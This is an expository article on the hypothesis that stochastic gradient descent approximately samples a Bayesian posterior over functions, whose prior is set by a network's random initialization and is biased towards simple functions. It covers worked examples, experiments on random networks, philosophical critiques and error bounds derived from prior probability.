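# Gradient descent as approximate Bayesian inference over a fixed prior on functions

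## The claim: training as conditioning a prior over functions

A neural network is a program that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. Before training, the weights are random, but the network already computes a function because it gives a label for any image. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and some functions come up far more often than others when the weights are drawn at random.

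Since 2018 a line of research, much of it by the physicist Ard Louis and co-workers at Oxford, has held that this initial distribution largely explains which function training finds. On this account gradient descent, the standard training method, behaves roughly like Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. In effect, it starts from the distribution over functions that random weights produce (the prior), rules out every function that disagrees with the examples, and ends at one of the remaining functions with probability proportional to its prior probability.

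Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, credit Radford Neal with showing in 1996 that random networks become Gaussian processes in the limit of infinite width. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the outputs at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) draws the lesson from this work and its successors that architecture and initialization define a prior over functions before training. The newer claim is that ordinary training, though not designed to be Bayesian, samples from the matching posterior.

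### Weights, loss and gradient descent

Each layer of a textbook neural network multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of further weights (the biases) and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x). *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) explains how training then becomes a minimization problem. Practitioners minimize a smooth function, the loss, in place of the share of examples that the network gets wrong, because that share changes in jumps and a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged. For labels y = ±1 and a real-valued output h, one common loss is log(1 + exp(−hy)), which is close to zero when h has the right sign and is large in magnitude, and which grows as h moves in the wrong direction.

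Write L(w) for the average loss over the training examples at weights w. Its gradient ∇L(w) lists how fast the loss rises with each weight, and the chain rule, applied backwards through the layers (backpropagation), supplies it cheaply. Gradient descent takes repeated small steps downhill,

w ← w − η ∇L(w),

where η sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which goes back to the statisticians Robbins and Monro, replaces the full gradient with an estimate from one example or a small random batch. The steps are noisier and much cheaper.

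Practitioners want generalization, meaning accuracy on inputs outside the training set, and a low training loss does not guarantee it. Bottou and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the stored label for every training input and answers arbitrarily on all others. It makes no training errors but is useless on new inputs.

### Why fitting the data is not enough

Classical learning theory explains when to expect generalization. It bounds the gap between training error and true error whenever the method chooses from a class of functions with limited capacity, which is roughly a limited ability to fit arbitrary labels (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). Modern networks are typically overparameterized, with more weights than training examples, often many more, and the bounds become vacuous.

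Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, illustrated the problem with an experiment that much later work takes as its starting point. They replaced the labels in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, with random ones, so the images no longer carried any information about the labels. A small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 weights, still fitted the random labels perfectly, and scored 9.78% on test images, which is chance level for ten classes. With the true labels, the same network also fitted the training data perfectly but scored 85.75% on test images, even without data augmentation and weight decay, two common ways to reduce overfitting. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training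 accuracy on random labels without any tuning for the purpose. They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random-label results rule out the possibility that SGD reaches only a small, well-behaved subset of the functions the architecture can express. If that subset were small, training error would be close to true error. True error is necessarily high on random labels, so training error should have been high too, but it was close to zero.

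The examples therefore leave many functions possible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, quantify this for functions that map seven bits to one. There are 128 possible inputs, and if a network is trained on the labels of 64 of them, 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, functions fit those labels perfectly. A learner that picked one of these uniformly at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Trained networks do vary in this way when the labels are random. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that had memorized the same random labels agreed on the training images but differed substantially on unseen ones. Something besides fit must determine which function a network learns, and this is usually called inductive bias.

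Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in SGD. For a linear model that starts at zero, each step adds a multiple of some training input, so the final weights are a combination of training inputs. Exactly one such combination fits the labels, and it has the smallest norm (the length of the weight vector) of the infinitely many perfect fits. But Zhang and colleagues also found that this bias explains little. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step halved the test error even though it raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. The Oxford group looked instead at how weights relate to functions.

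### Bayes' rule over functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave the name "parameter-function map" to the map M that takes a setting of the weights, θ, to the function the network then computes. Training changes the weights, but generalization depends only on the function, so it matters how much of weight space M sends to each function. In experiments, researchers usually identify a function with its labels on a finite list of inputs, such as the training set plus a test set, which leaves finitely many functions to consider.

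Let p(θ) be the distribution that supplies the initial weights. The prior over functions is the probability that a random network computes f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

Here 1[·] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The support of the prior is the set of functions with P(f) > 0.

Now take a training set S of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, assume that the labels contain no noise. The likelihood P(S|f) is then 1 if f gives the right label on every training input and 0 otherwise, and Bayes' rule yields the Bayesian posterior over functions:

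P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

The denominator P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit S. Conditioning on S rules out every function that makes even one mistake on S, and the remaining functions keep their relative odds. If f was a thousand times as probable as g beforehand and both fit, f is still a thousand times as probable afterwards. We can sample from this posterior without calculus by drawing random weights repeatedly until the network fits S. This procedure, called guess-and-check, takes 1/P(S) draws on average, so it is impractical for all but very small training sets.

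Real training does something else. It starts from random weights and runs SGD until the network first makes no training errors (experimenters discard runs that never get there). The training distribution is the probability that this ends at f:

P_SGD(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[M(θ′) = f] p_SGD(θ′|θ, S) p(θ) dθ dθ′

where p_SGD(θ′|θ, S) is the probability density for SGD to stop at θ′ if it started at θ. The two distributions measure different volumes. P_B depends on the region of weights that already compute f, and P_SGD on the region of starting points from which training leads to f. Nothing in the definitions makes these match. The central claim is that they nearly do:

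P_SGD(f|S) ≈ P_B(f|S)

In the claim about SGD, "Bayesian" means that a trained network is treated as a random draw from the posterior, rather than as an average over it or its most probable setting. A second run from fresh initial weights is another draw. Wilson and Izmailov instead regard averaging over many settings of the weights, each in proportion to its posterior probability, as the mark of a Bayesian method, and they treat ordinary training as a crude approximation that uses only the most probable setting.

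### A threshold unit worked out in full

The smallest useful case is a threshold unit with three weights. It outputs sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), which is +1 when the sum is positive and −1 when it is negative. If x₁ and x₂ can each be +1 or −1, there are four possible inputs and 2⁴ = 16 conceivable functions. The weights w₁, w₂ and b are independent and uniformly distributed on [−1, 1].

Each draw can be split into three magnitudes and three signs. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) use this device in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* to prove a more general result about units without b. On every input the sum consists of |w₁|, |w₂| and |b|, each with a plus or a minus in front. Suppose first that one magnitude dominates, meaning that it exceeds the sum of the other two, so its term alone determines the output. If |b| = t, the pairs (|w₁|, |w₂|)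 with a sum below t fill a triangle of area t²/2. The average of t²/2 over t from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so |b| dominates with probability 1/6. By symmetry, |w₁| and |w₂| each dominate with probability 1/6 too. When |b| dominates, the unit computes one of the two constant functions, depending on the sign of b, so each constant has prior probability 1/12. When |w₁| dominates, the function is x₁ or −x₁, and when |w₂| dominates it is x₂ or −x₂, again with probability 1/12 each.

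In the other half of draws, no magnitude dominates. Any two terms with the same sign then outweigh the third, so the output is the majority of the three signs. The eight sign patterns of (w₁, w₂, b) are equally likely and each produces a different function, so each of these functions has probability 1/16 overall. A positive b gives an OR (at least one of the other two terms must be positive), and a negative b gives an AND (both must be).

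That makes fourteen functions, and their probabilities add up to 1. The unit cannot compute the other two, which are XOR (+1 exactly when the inputs differ) and its negation. The unit's sums at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to 2b, and so do its sums at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). But XOR needs the first total to be negative and the second to be positive, and its negation needs the reverse.

Suppose the training set has two examples, +1 at (1, 1) and +1 at (1, −1). Four functions in the support fit both, and their total prior probability is P(S) = 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 7/24, so guess-and-check would take about 3.4 draws on average. Dividing each of the four prior probabilities by 7/24 gives the posterior.

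| Functions | Number | Prior of each | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | 2 | 1/12 | 2/7 for "always +1", 0 for the other |
| x₁, −x₁, x₂, −x₂ | 4 | 1/12 | 2/7 for x₁, 0 for the others |
| AND and OR types | 8 | 1/16 | 3/14 each for "x₁ or x₂" and "x₁ or not x₂", 0 for the others |
| XOR and its negation | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme fails on XOR data, but only at the fourth example. The first three examples are −1 at (1, 1) and +1 at both (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Exactly one function in the support fits them, the one that gives +1 everywhere except at (1, 1), so its posterior probability is 1. The fourth example, −1 at (−1, −1), contradicts this function. Now P(S) = 0, and Bayes' rule gives 0/0, so the posterior is undefined. Gradient descent would still run on these four examples, but it would never reach zero errors, so P_SGD is undefined too.

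The prior probabilities depend on the distribution of the weights. If b were drawn from [−2, 2] instead, each constant function would have prior probability 1/4 rather than 1/12, but the same fourteen functions would have nonzero probability.

Gradient descent does not exactly reproduce the posterior in this toy case. Suppose we keep the original ranges and the two examples at x₁ = 1, train on the loss log(1 + exp(−hy)) with the full gradient and very small steps, and stop once both labels are right. Because x₁ = 1 in both examples, w₁ and b always receive the same adjustment, so w₁ − b keeps its initial random value. The two examples push w₂ in opposite directions, and the one that fits worse pushes harder, so |w₂| shrinks. At the unseen inputs the unit's sum is b − w₁ + w₂x₂, which gives them different labels, as the OR types do, only if |w₂| exceeds |w₁ − b|. This inequality holds for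 5/12 of all random draws, the sum of the priors of the functions whose labels differ at those inputs. Training can make the inequality false but never make it true. Gradient descent therefore ends at one of the two OR types with probability below 5/12, or 0.417, whereas Bayes' rule gives 3/7, or 0.429. This doesn't refute the claim, which concerns overparameterized networks rather than a unit with three weights, but it shows that the approximate equality is a substantive statement about training and can fail.

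### Three claims of rising strength

"Training is Bayesian inference over a fixed prior" bundles together three claims that need separate evidence.

The weakest claim is that the prior's support is fixed, meaning that the architecture and initial weight distribution determine which functions have positive probability before any data arrive. This is close to true by definition. Training can move the weights outside the region that the initial draws cover, but this gives the threshold unit no new functions, because multiplying all three weights by the same positive number doesn't change any output. Gaussian initial weights cover all of weight space anyway, so the only expressible functions with zero probability are those that require an exact relationship among the weights.

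The next claim is that the prior is strongly uneven within its support. For the threshold unit, the most probable functions in the support are only 4/3 as probable as the least probable. For larger networks, the reported probabilities span many orders of magnitude, with simple functions the most probable. If that is right, it explains much of the random-label puzzle without invoking SGD. A random labelling has a tiny but nonzero probability, so the prior can be conditioned on it, and a sensible labelling has a much larger probability. Wilson and Izmailov showed the same pattern in Gaussian processes, which fitted randomly labelled images perfectly and still generalized when the labels were clean. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) shows it in a polynomial of order 150 with a heavier penalty on the higher powers. The polynomial fits pure noise, but gives a reasonable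 curve when the data have structure.

How much an uneven prior explains is a matter of dispute. Wilson leans on an old theorem: for any prior chosen before seeing the n training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate of every function h exceeds its training error by at most

√[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

A function that fits the data and has high prior probability thus comes with a good guarantee. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that bounds of this family give a tight guarantee only when the data admit such a function. That is an assumption about the learning problem, and calling the favoured functions "simple" does not justify it. The objection seems correct, so an uneven prior explains generalization only if it also gives high probability to functions that fit real tasks.

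The strongest claim is that training samples functions in proportion to the prior. Valle Pérez and colleagues needed this to apply their error bounds to trained networks, so they informally assumed that SGD samples the zero-error region "close to uniformly". Mingard and colleagues tested the claim experimentally in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* and reported close agreement to first order. It remains contested. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes earlier experiments with up to 32 training examples in which guess-and-check networks generalized worse than SGD-trained ones. Its own experiments find that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows. If proportional sampling fails, the claims of a fixed support and an uneven prior would still hold, but SGD would add its own bias.

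Suppose all three claims hold for a network that, late in training, starts to follow a rule that nothing in its earlier behaviour suggested. Is this an ordinary update that shifts probability among functions in the prior's support, or can a learner come to consider possibilities it could not consider before, even though some setting of its weights always encoded them?

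## Sampling untrained networks: how far the prior favours simple functions

We can find out whether a network's prior is uneven without training it, by repeatedly drawing random weights and recording which function the network computes. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this in 2018 and argued that simple functions come up most often. That claim requires an objective measure of simplicity.

### Kolmogorov complexity and its stand-ins

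The usual theoretical measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops, when run on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. Switching to another universal computer changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because a fixed-length program can make one machine imitate the other. No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x, so experimenters use computable substitutes.

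For functions from seven bits to one, Valle Pérez and colleagues listed the 128 outputs in a fixed order and asked how well the resulting string compresses. Their main measure builds on an algorithm that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976, which reads a string from left to right and cuts it into "words", each the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. If N(x) is the number of words and xᴿ is the string read backwards, the Lempel-Ziv complexity of a string of length n is

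K_LZ(x) = log₂(n) · [N(x) + N(xᴿ)] / 2

except that strings of all zeros or all ones get the value log₂(n). With n = 128, the two constant functions score 7. The alternating string 0101… splits into 0, 1 and one long repetition, so it scores 21. A typical random string scores well over 100.

For images, the stand-in for complexity is instead the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the decision boundaries, where the label changes, lie around the data. The ratio is high if small changes would flip the labels of many images.

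### The simplicity bound

The theoretical argument for a simplicity bias comes from algorithmic information theory, the study of description lengths. Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived a bound in 2018 for input-output maps in general, and Valle Pérez and colleagues applied it to the map from weights to functions:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a K̃(f) + b)

Here K̃ is the chosen stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. The constants a and b depend on the map and on K̃ but not on f.

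The reason behind the bound is easiest to see with true Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the weights have finite precision, so that there are finitely many settings. Anyone with a description of the map can run every setting through it, tabulate how often each function comes up, and assign each function a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, with short codewords for frequent functions. A program that contains the description of the map and the codeword for f can then reconstruct f. Because K(f) is the length of the shortest such program,

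K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + K(map) + constant,

and rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + K(map) + constant). If the map is simple, a function with high probability must have a short description.

Valle Pérez and colleagues list five conditions for using the bound in practice:

- The map has a much shorter description than its typical outputs.
- It has many more inputs than outputs, so that probabilities can vary.
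- The number of outputs is large.
- The map is nonlinear.
- It does not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs such as the digits of π, which look complex to a compressor although a short program generates them.

Networks plausibly meet the first condition. A program for the map only has to read in the weights, fill in the architecture and evaluate it on every input. The information this takes grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of input bits, n, while a typical function of n bits takes 2ⁿ bits to describe. Valle Pérez and colleagues regard the last condition as the least understood.

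As Mingard and colleagues noted in 2019, the bound is rigorous only for true Kolmogorov complexity and large K(f), so why it also works with compressors on short strings is not fully understood. The bound also does not imply any bias, since a map that gave all 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits the same probability would satisfy it too. Showing whether networks are biased, and how strongly, requires a measurement or a separate proof.

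### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each, and one Boolean output. This network can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions from seven bits to one. They sampled the weights up to 10¹⁰ times, from Gaussian and uniform distributions of several widths, and counted how often each function appeared. The choice of distribution made very little difference.

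The functions' frequencies followed Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank. The r-th most frequent function had a probability of about 1/(88.7 r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸, so the fit had no adjustable parameters. If the law holds at every rank, the most frequent function has a probability of about 1% and the rarest about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, a range of about 39 orders of magnitude.

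Most of that range is extrapolation, because ten billion draws provide little information about any function rarer than one in ten billion. By the fitted law, only about 10⁸ functions are more common than that, and together they would account for roughly a fifth of all draws. The other four fifths would go to functions that appear at most once in the sample.

In a sample of 10⁸ draws, every high-probability function was simple, as measured by Lempel-Ziv complexity. As complexity increased, the highest probability at each level fell roughly as the bound predicts. Probability also correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean formula for the function and with two measures of how sensitive its output is to changes in the input.

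For images, direct counting fails because almost no labelling appears twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore calculated probabilities from the Gaussian process that describes the network in the infinite-width limit. They checked this method on ten MNIST images, which have only 1,024 possible two-class labellings. The frequencies from 10⁷ random networks with two hidden layers of 784 neurons agreed closely with the Gaussian process probabilities. They then had 250 random convolutional networks (an architecture for images) label 1,000 CIFAR10 images, and found that the more probable labellings had lower critical sample ratios. This supports a simplicity bias in larger networks, but the evidence is much weaker than in the Boolean case because little can be inferred about the whole prior from 250 draws.

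### A proof for the smallest network

In the same 2019 paper, Mingard and colleagues proved that at least one kind of network is biased, which the bound does not show. They considered a threshold unit with n inputs, each 0 or 1, and no constant term. The unit outputs 1 for some number t of the 2ⁿ possible input combinations. They proved that if the weight distribution is symmetric under changes of sign, every value of t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ.

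The case n = 2 shows how this works. Suppose |w₁| is larger than |w₂|. If both weights are positive, the unit outputs 1 on every input except (0, 0), so t = 3. If only w₁ is positive, it outputs 1 on (1, 0) and (1, 1), so t = 2. If only w₂ is positive, it outputs 1 on (0, 1) alone, so t = 1. If neither is positive, it never outputs 1, so t = 0. The four sign patterns are equally likely, and each gives a different value of t. By the general proof, sign patterns and values of t match one-to-one for any n and any magnitudes.

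A uniform distribution over t gives a very uneven distribution over functions, because few functions have an extreme t. With n = 7, only one function has t = 0, so it has probability 1/128. Seven expressible functions have t = 1, so each has probability 1/896 on average. For each t near the middle of the range, the same 1/128 is split among far more functions. Mingard and colleagues call this a bias towards low entropy, where a function has low entropy if nearly all its outputs are the same.

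Functions with few 1s or few 0s also have short formulas, so the theorem implies a bias towards simplicity. For n = 7, it implies that more than 11% of random units compute a function that can be written with fewer than 100 logical connectives. The paper estimates that a function picked uniformly from all 2¹²⁸ has about a four in a billion chance of being that simple. Mingard and colleagues also proved that adding ReLU layers to infinitely wide networks strengthens the bias towards low entropy.

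But lopsidedness and simplicity are different properties. The function that returns its first input, for example, is very simple and perfectly balanced. Among functions with the same t, simpler ones tended to come up more often in the experiments, but how much more often depended on the weight distribution. The theorem does not cover this part of the bias.

Later work emphasised the activation function, the nonlinearity inside each neuron. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that Teney and co-workers, building on 2024 experiments with random networks, attribute the simplicity bias to the ReLU activation function. According to Teney and co-workers, ReLU networks are close to optimal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tabular data.

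### Weakening the bias on purpose

Any correlation these measurements show between simple priors and good generalization could come from some other property of networks. This is hard to test with ReLU, because the bias toward simple functions hardly changes whatever the initial weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) got around this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by switching to tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1.

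The behaviour of a deep tanh network depends on σ_w, which sets the spread of its initial weights. When σ_w is small, different inputs produce more similar activity with each layer. Above a threshold, the network is chaotic, and even similar inputs drift apart. The preprint *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) proves that, in the limit of infinite width, infinite depth and unboundedly large σ_w, the outputs on any m inputs become independent coin flips. Every function on those inputs then has probability 2⁻ᵐ, so the simplicity bias is gone. How quickly the bias fades as networks approach this limit is an open question.

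The main experiment used networks with seven Boolean inputs and ten layers of width 40. With σ_w = 1, the prior estimated from 10⁸ random draws resembled that of a ReLU network. With σ_w = 8, deep in the chaotic regime, the prior was flatter but still far from uniform. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions remained about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function.

That preference for simplicity is too weak to make simple functions likely overall, because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. This is close to the result at σ_w = 1. If the probability instead falls as 2^(−αK) with α below 1, the total probability at complexity K grows as 2^((1−α)K). With α =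 0.9, the most complex functions of seven bits would together be about 7,000 times as probable as the simplest. At σ_w = 8, each of the simplest functions is about 10²⁵, or 2⁸³, times as probable as a typical complex one, but there are nearly 2¹²⁸ others, so random networks almost always compute something complex.

Simplicity bias can make each simple function far more probable than each complex one and still leave a random network computing a complex function most of the time. Even at σ_w = 1, the function a random network computes is not especially likely to be simple, though it is much more likely to be simple than a function picked uniformly at random.

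The team then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64, using 1,000 random starts for each target function. They trained with a variant of SGD that concentrates on the examples the network currently gets wrong. On simple targets, the σ_w = 8 networks made many more errors than the σ_w = 1 networks. The σ_w = 8 networks typically learned functions more complex than the target, whereas the most common function learned at σ_w = 1 was simpler. On very complex targets, both did badly.

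Mingard and colleagues also set a ceiling on complexity and discarded every trained network whose function exceeded it. A ceiling below the target's complexity usually made it impossible to fit the data. For a learner that picks uniformly among the permitted functions that fit, the error rose in proportion to the ceiling. But raising the ceiling above the target's complexity hardly affected the σ_w = 1 networks, which rarely produced the more complex functions this allowed, so a strong enough prior can serve the same purpose as an explicit limit on complexity.

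Changing the initial weights also changes where gradient descent starts and how it moves, so poor generalization at σ_w = 8 doesn't by itself show that the prior is responsible. The study's best evidence on this point is a prediction that uses no training. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)ᵐ. For each level of complexity K, the team averaged this probability over the five functions with the lowest ε, multiplied it by the prior probability of K, and rescaled the results to sum to one. The predicted distributions over complexity showed the same main trends as those of the trained networks, for both values of σ_w, several targets and several training-set sizes. Using one or fifty functions per level instead of five changed little.

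This is good evidence that the prior drives the difference between the two networks, at least when functions are grouped by complexity. Agreement on the probabilities of individual functions is a stricter test, and it requires counting how many trained networks arrive at each function.

The evidence from images supports the same conclusion but is less complete. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 CIFAR10 images. Generalization worsened when they increased σ_w or the number of layers, either of which pushes a network further into the chaotic regime. On MNIST, random networks with σ_w = 2 also produced labellings with much higher critical sample ratios than those with σ_w = 1. The advantage of the more biased networks shrank when the team made the target more complex by replacing a quarter or half of the training labels with wrong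 ones. The systems were too large for the team to repeat the prediction from the prior.

The study also shows that the "fixed prior" can depend on the distribution of initial weights. This distribution barely matters for ReLU networks on Boolean inputs, but it can determine whether deep tanh networks generalize.

### Simple functions that are improbable

The bound implies that functions with high prior probability are simple. The converse doesn't follow, because the bound only sets an upper limit on P(f), and a simple function's probability may be far below that limit.

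XOR is an extreme case because it has a very short description, but a single threshold unit computes it with probability zero. The identity function, which copies its input to its output, is a subtler case because a network can express it easily. Suppose a network has seven inputs, each +1 or −1, and seven outputs, each a threshold unit without a constant term, with weights uniform on [−1, 1]. An output copies its own input only if the weight on that input is positive and larger than the sum of the magnitudes of the other six weights. By the same calculation as for the unit with three weights, with 1/7! in place of 1/3!, this happens with probability 1/(2 × 7!) = 1/10,080. The seven outputs are independent and each must copy its own input, so the identity has a prior probability of 10,080⁻⁷, or about 10⁻²⁸.

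A program for copying applies one rule to every bit in a loop. A network with random weights has no loop, so its weights must implement the rule separately for each output. The same gap between description length and prior probability should appear whenever a target's short description relies on reusing a step that the network would have to implement many times. A learner that samples from the Bayesian posterior may need many more examples to learn such a target than we would expect from its short description.

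Valle Pérez and colleagues point to companion results which imply that a randomly drawn output typically lies close to the bound on a logarithmic scale. Functions far below the bound exist, but they should therefore account for little of the total probability. This is reassuring about the average behaviour of random networks, but it doesn't help someone whose target function is one of the exceptions.

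Lempel-Ziv complexity, a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which is not a property of the function. Measures of complexity can also disagree sharply. The parity function, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, has a short description, but changing any one input changes its output, so it is maximally complex when measured by sensitivity. Kolmogorov complexity itself varies between universal computers by up to a constant, and for strings of only 128 bits that constant may be as large as the complexities themselves.

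Several complexity measures correlate with one another and with P(f), the probability that a random network produces the function f, across the Boolean functions that such networks produce. The main finding therefore does not depend on one compressor. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, nobody had made the same comparison for standard image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR10. "Simple" is therefore best read as "simple by these measures", and extending the finding to Kolmogorov complexity is a conjecture.

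### Does simplicity explain or justify anything?

Two philosophical papers from 2026 argue that Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simpler hypotheses, does not explain why a prior that favours simple functions should help a network predict correctly.

Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the classical guarantees depend on the capacity of a whole class of functions, regardless of how complex its members are. A small class of complicated functions has the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones, and the class of curves sin(αx) has infinite capacity despite having only one adjustable number. The newer explanations of deep learning attribute simplicity to individual functions instead, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for this approach. Whether a function counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe it. They therefore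 object that calling functions "simple" does not justify favouring them.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) addresses a more ambitious version of the idea. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence by, in effect, feeding random programs to a universal computer, so that sequences with shorter programs receive more probability. His predictor eventually gets the probabilities right for any source that a computer could simulate. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the optimality of Solomonoff's method might help explain neural networks, since both include all hypotheses and exponentially prefer the simple ones.

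Sterkenburg replies that Solomonoff's predictor succeeds because it gives some positive weight to every computable hypothesis, not because it prefers short programs. The proof requires only those positive weights, so weights that ignore simplicity would work equally well. No actual learning method can give positive weight to every computable hypothesis, because the predictor is uncomputable. Every probability distribution also corresponds to some code that gives probable things short codewords. Any prior therefore counts as a simplicity prior under a suitable code, and calling one prior a proxy for "the" universal simplicity prior adds little.

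The best reply starts by giving up the claim that the network's prior is a proxy for Solomonoff's universal prior. Lempel and Ziv proposed their measure in 1976 to gauge the complexity of finite sequences, not to fit neural networks, so its match with the network's prior is an empirical finding that could have turned out otherwise. The networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 both favour simple functions, and the measured strength of that preference predicted which of them would generalize and on which targets. Sterkenburg himself calls the finding interesting and possibly significant. He rejects the claim about Solomonoff's prior, which the reply has already given up, and regards identifying the bias as only a starting point.

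The reply can be made without appealing to simplicity, because the prior probability of the training labels, P(S), involves no measure of complexity and no choice of language. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(S) for 10,000 images from each of several collections, again with Gaussian processes, and found that it fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more of the true labels with random ones. The prior therefore fits these image data much better than it fits noise, which is enough to explain why a learner that follows the prior does better on real labels than on random ones.

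It does not explain why real data should suit the prior, and the critics are right about that. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three possible answers. The world itself may be simple, though they find this hard to believe as a general claim. Some of the simplicity may come from the way people select, standardize and label data. Or the data may suit the prior only in particular domains, for reasons specific to each. They cite Batterman and Woodward, who argued in 2025 that natural images have characteristic statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit.

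The local answer has the most evidence. The 2023 preprint cites estimates that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, and that CIFAR10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, vary along about 35. These estimates don't justify expecting the same match in tabular data, or in any other domain where nobody has measured it.

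## Proofs about random networks that fit the data

Samples of untrained networks suggest that the prior suits image data, but they don't show how accurate a network drawn from the posterior must be on new images. Learning theory can put an upper limit on that network's error, as long as the prior doesn't depend on the training examples.

### From prior probability to a limit on error

Suppose a function f gives the wrong label on a share ε of all inputs. It fits one random example with probability 1 − ε and n independent examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Now give each function its own error limit:

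ε_f = [ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / n

A function f whose error exceeds its limit ε_f fits the training set with probability at most e^(−n ε_f) = δP(f). The prior probabilities add up to 1, so the probability that at least one such function fits is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every function f that fits has an error of at most ε_f.

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, a fitting function with prior probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ has an error of at most (230.3 + 4.6)/10,000, or about 2.3%. At 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ the limit is about 69%. The limit depends on the logarithm of P(f), so changing P(f) by a factor of a thousand changes the limit by only 0.07 percentage points, and a rough estimate of the prior is good enough. The square-root bound that Wilson uses gives about 11% in the first case. It is looser because it also covers functions that make some training errors.

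The argument fails if the prior depends on the examples. Someone who chose the prior after seeing them could give probability 1 to a lookup table of the training set, and the formula would then give an error bound below 0.05%.

A uniform prior gives no useful limit for large networks, so any useful limit has to come from the unevenness of the prior. For example, Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network had about 1.65 million weights for 50,000 images. Even if each weight could take only two values, and every setting of the weights computed a different function, a uniform prior over the settings would give a limit of about 2,300%.

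### The probability of the training labels

The prior probability of a single function is often too small to be useful, because functions that differ on even one obscure input are counted separately. A learner that samples from the posterior can return any function that fits the data, so the relevant quantity should be P(S), the total prior probability of all such functions.

To see that it does, write ε(f) for the true error of f and add up P(f)e^(nε(f)) over the functions that fit S. A given f fits a random training set with probability at most e^(−nε(f)), so the average of this sum over training sets is at most 1. A non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, by Markov's inequality. Dividing the sum by P(S) turns it into the average of e^(nε(f)) over the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ, that average is at most 1/(δP(S)), and taking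 logarithms gives

average error ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(1/δ)] / n.

This is the earlier limit with P(S) in place of P(f). Applying Markov's inequality again extends it to a single draw from the posterior and adds another small logarithm. If 10²⁹⁰⁰ functions fit, each with prior probability 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, then P(S) = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The average error is then at most 2.3%, although the limit for each function by itself is 69%.

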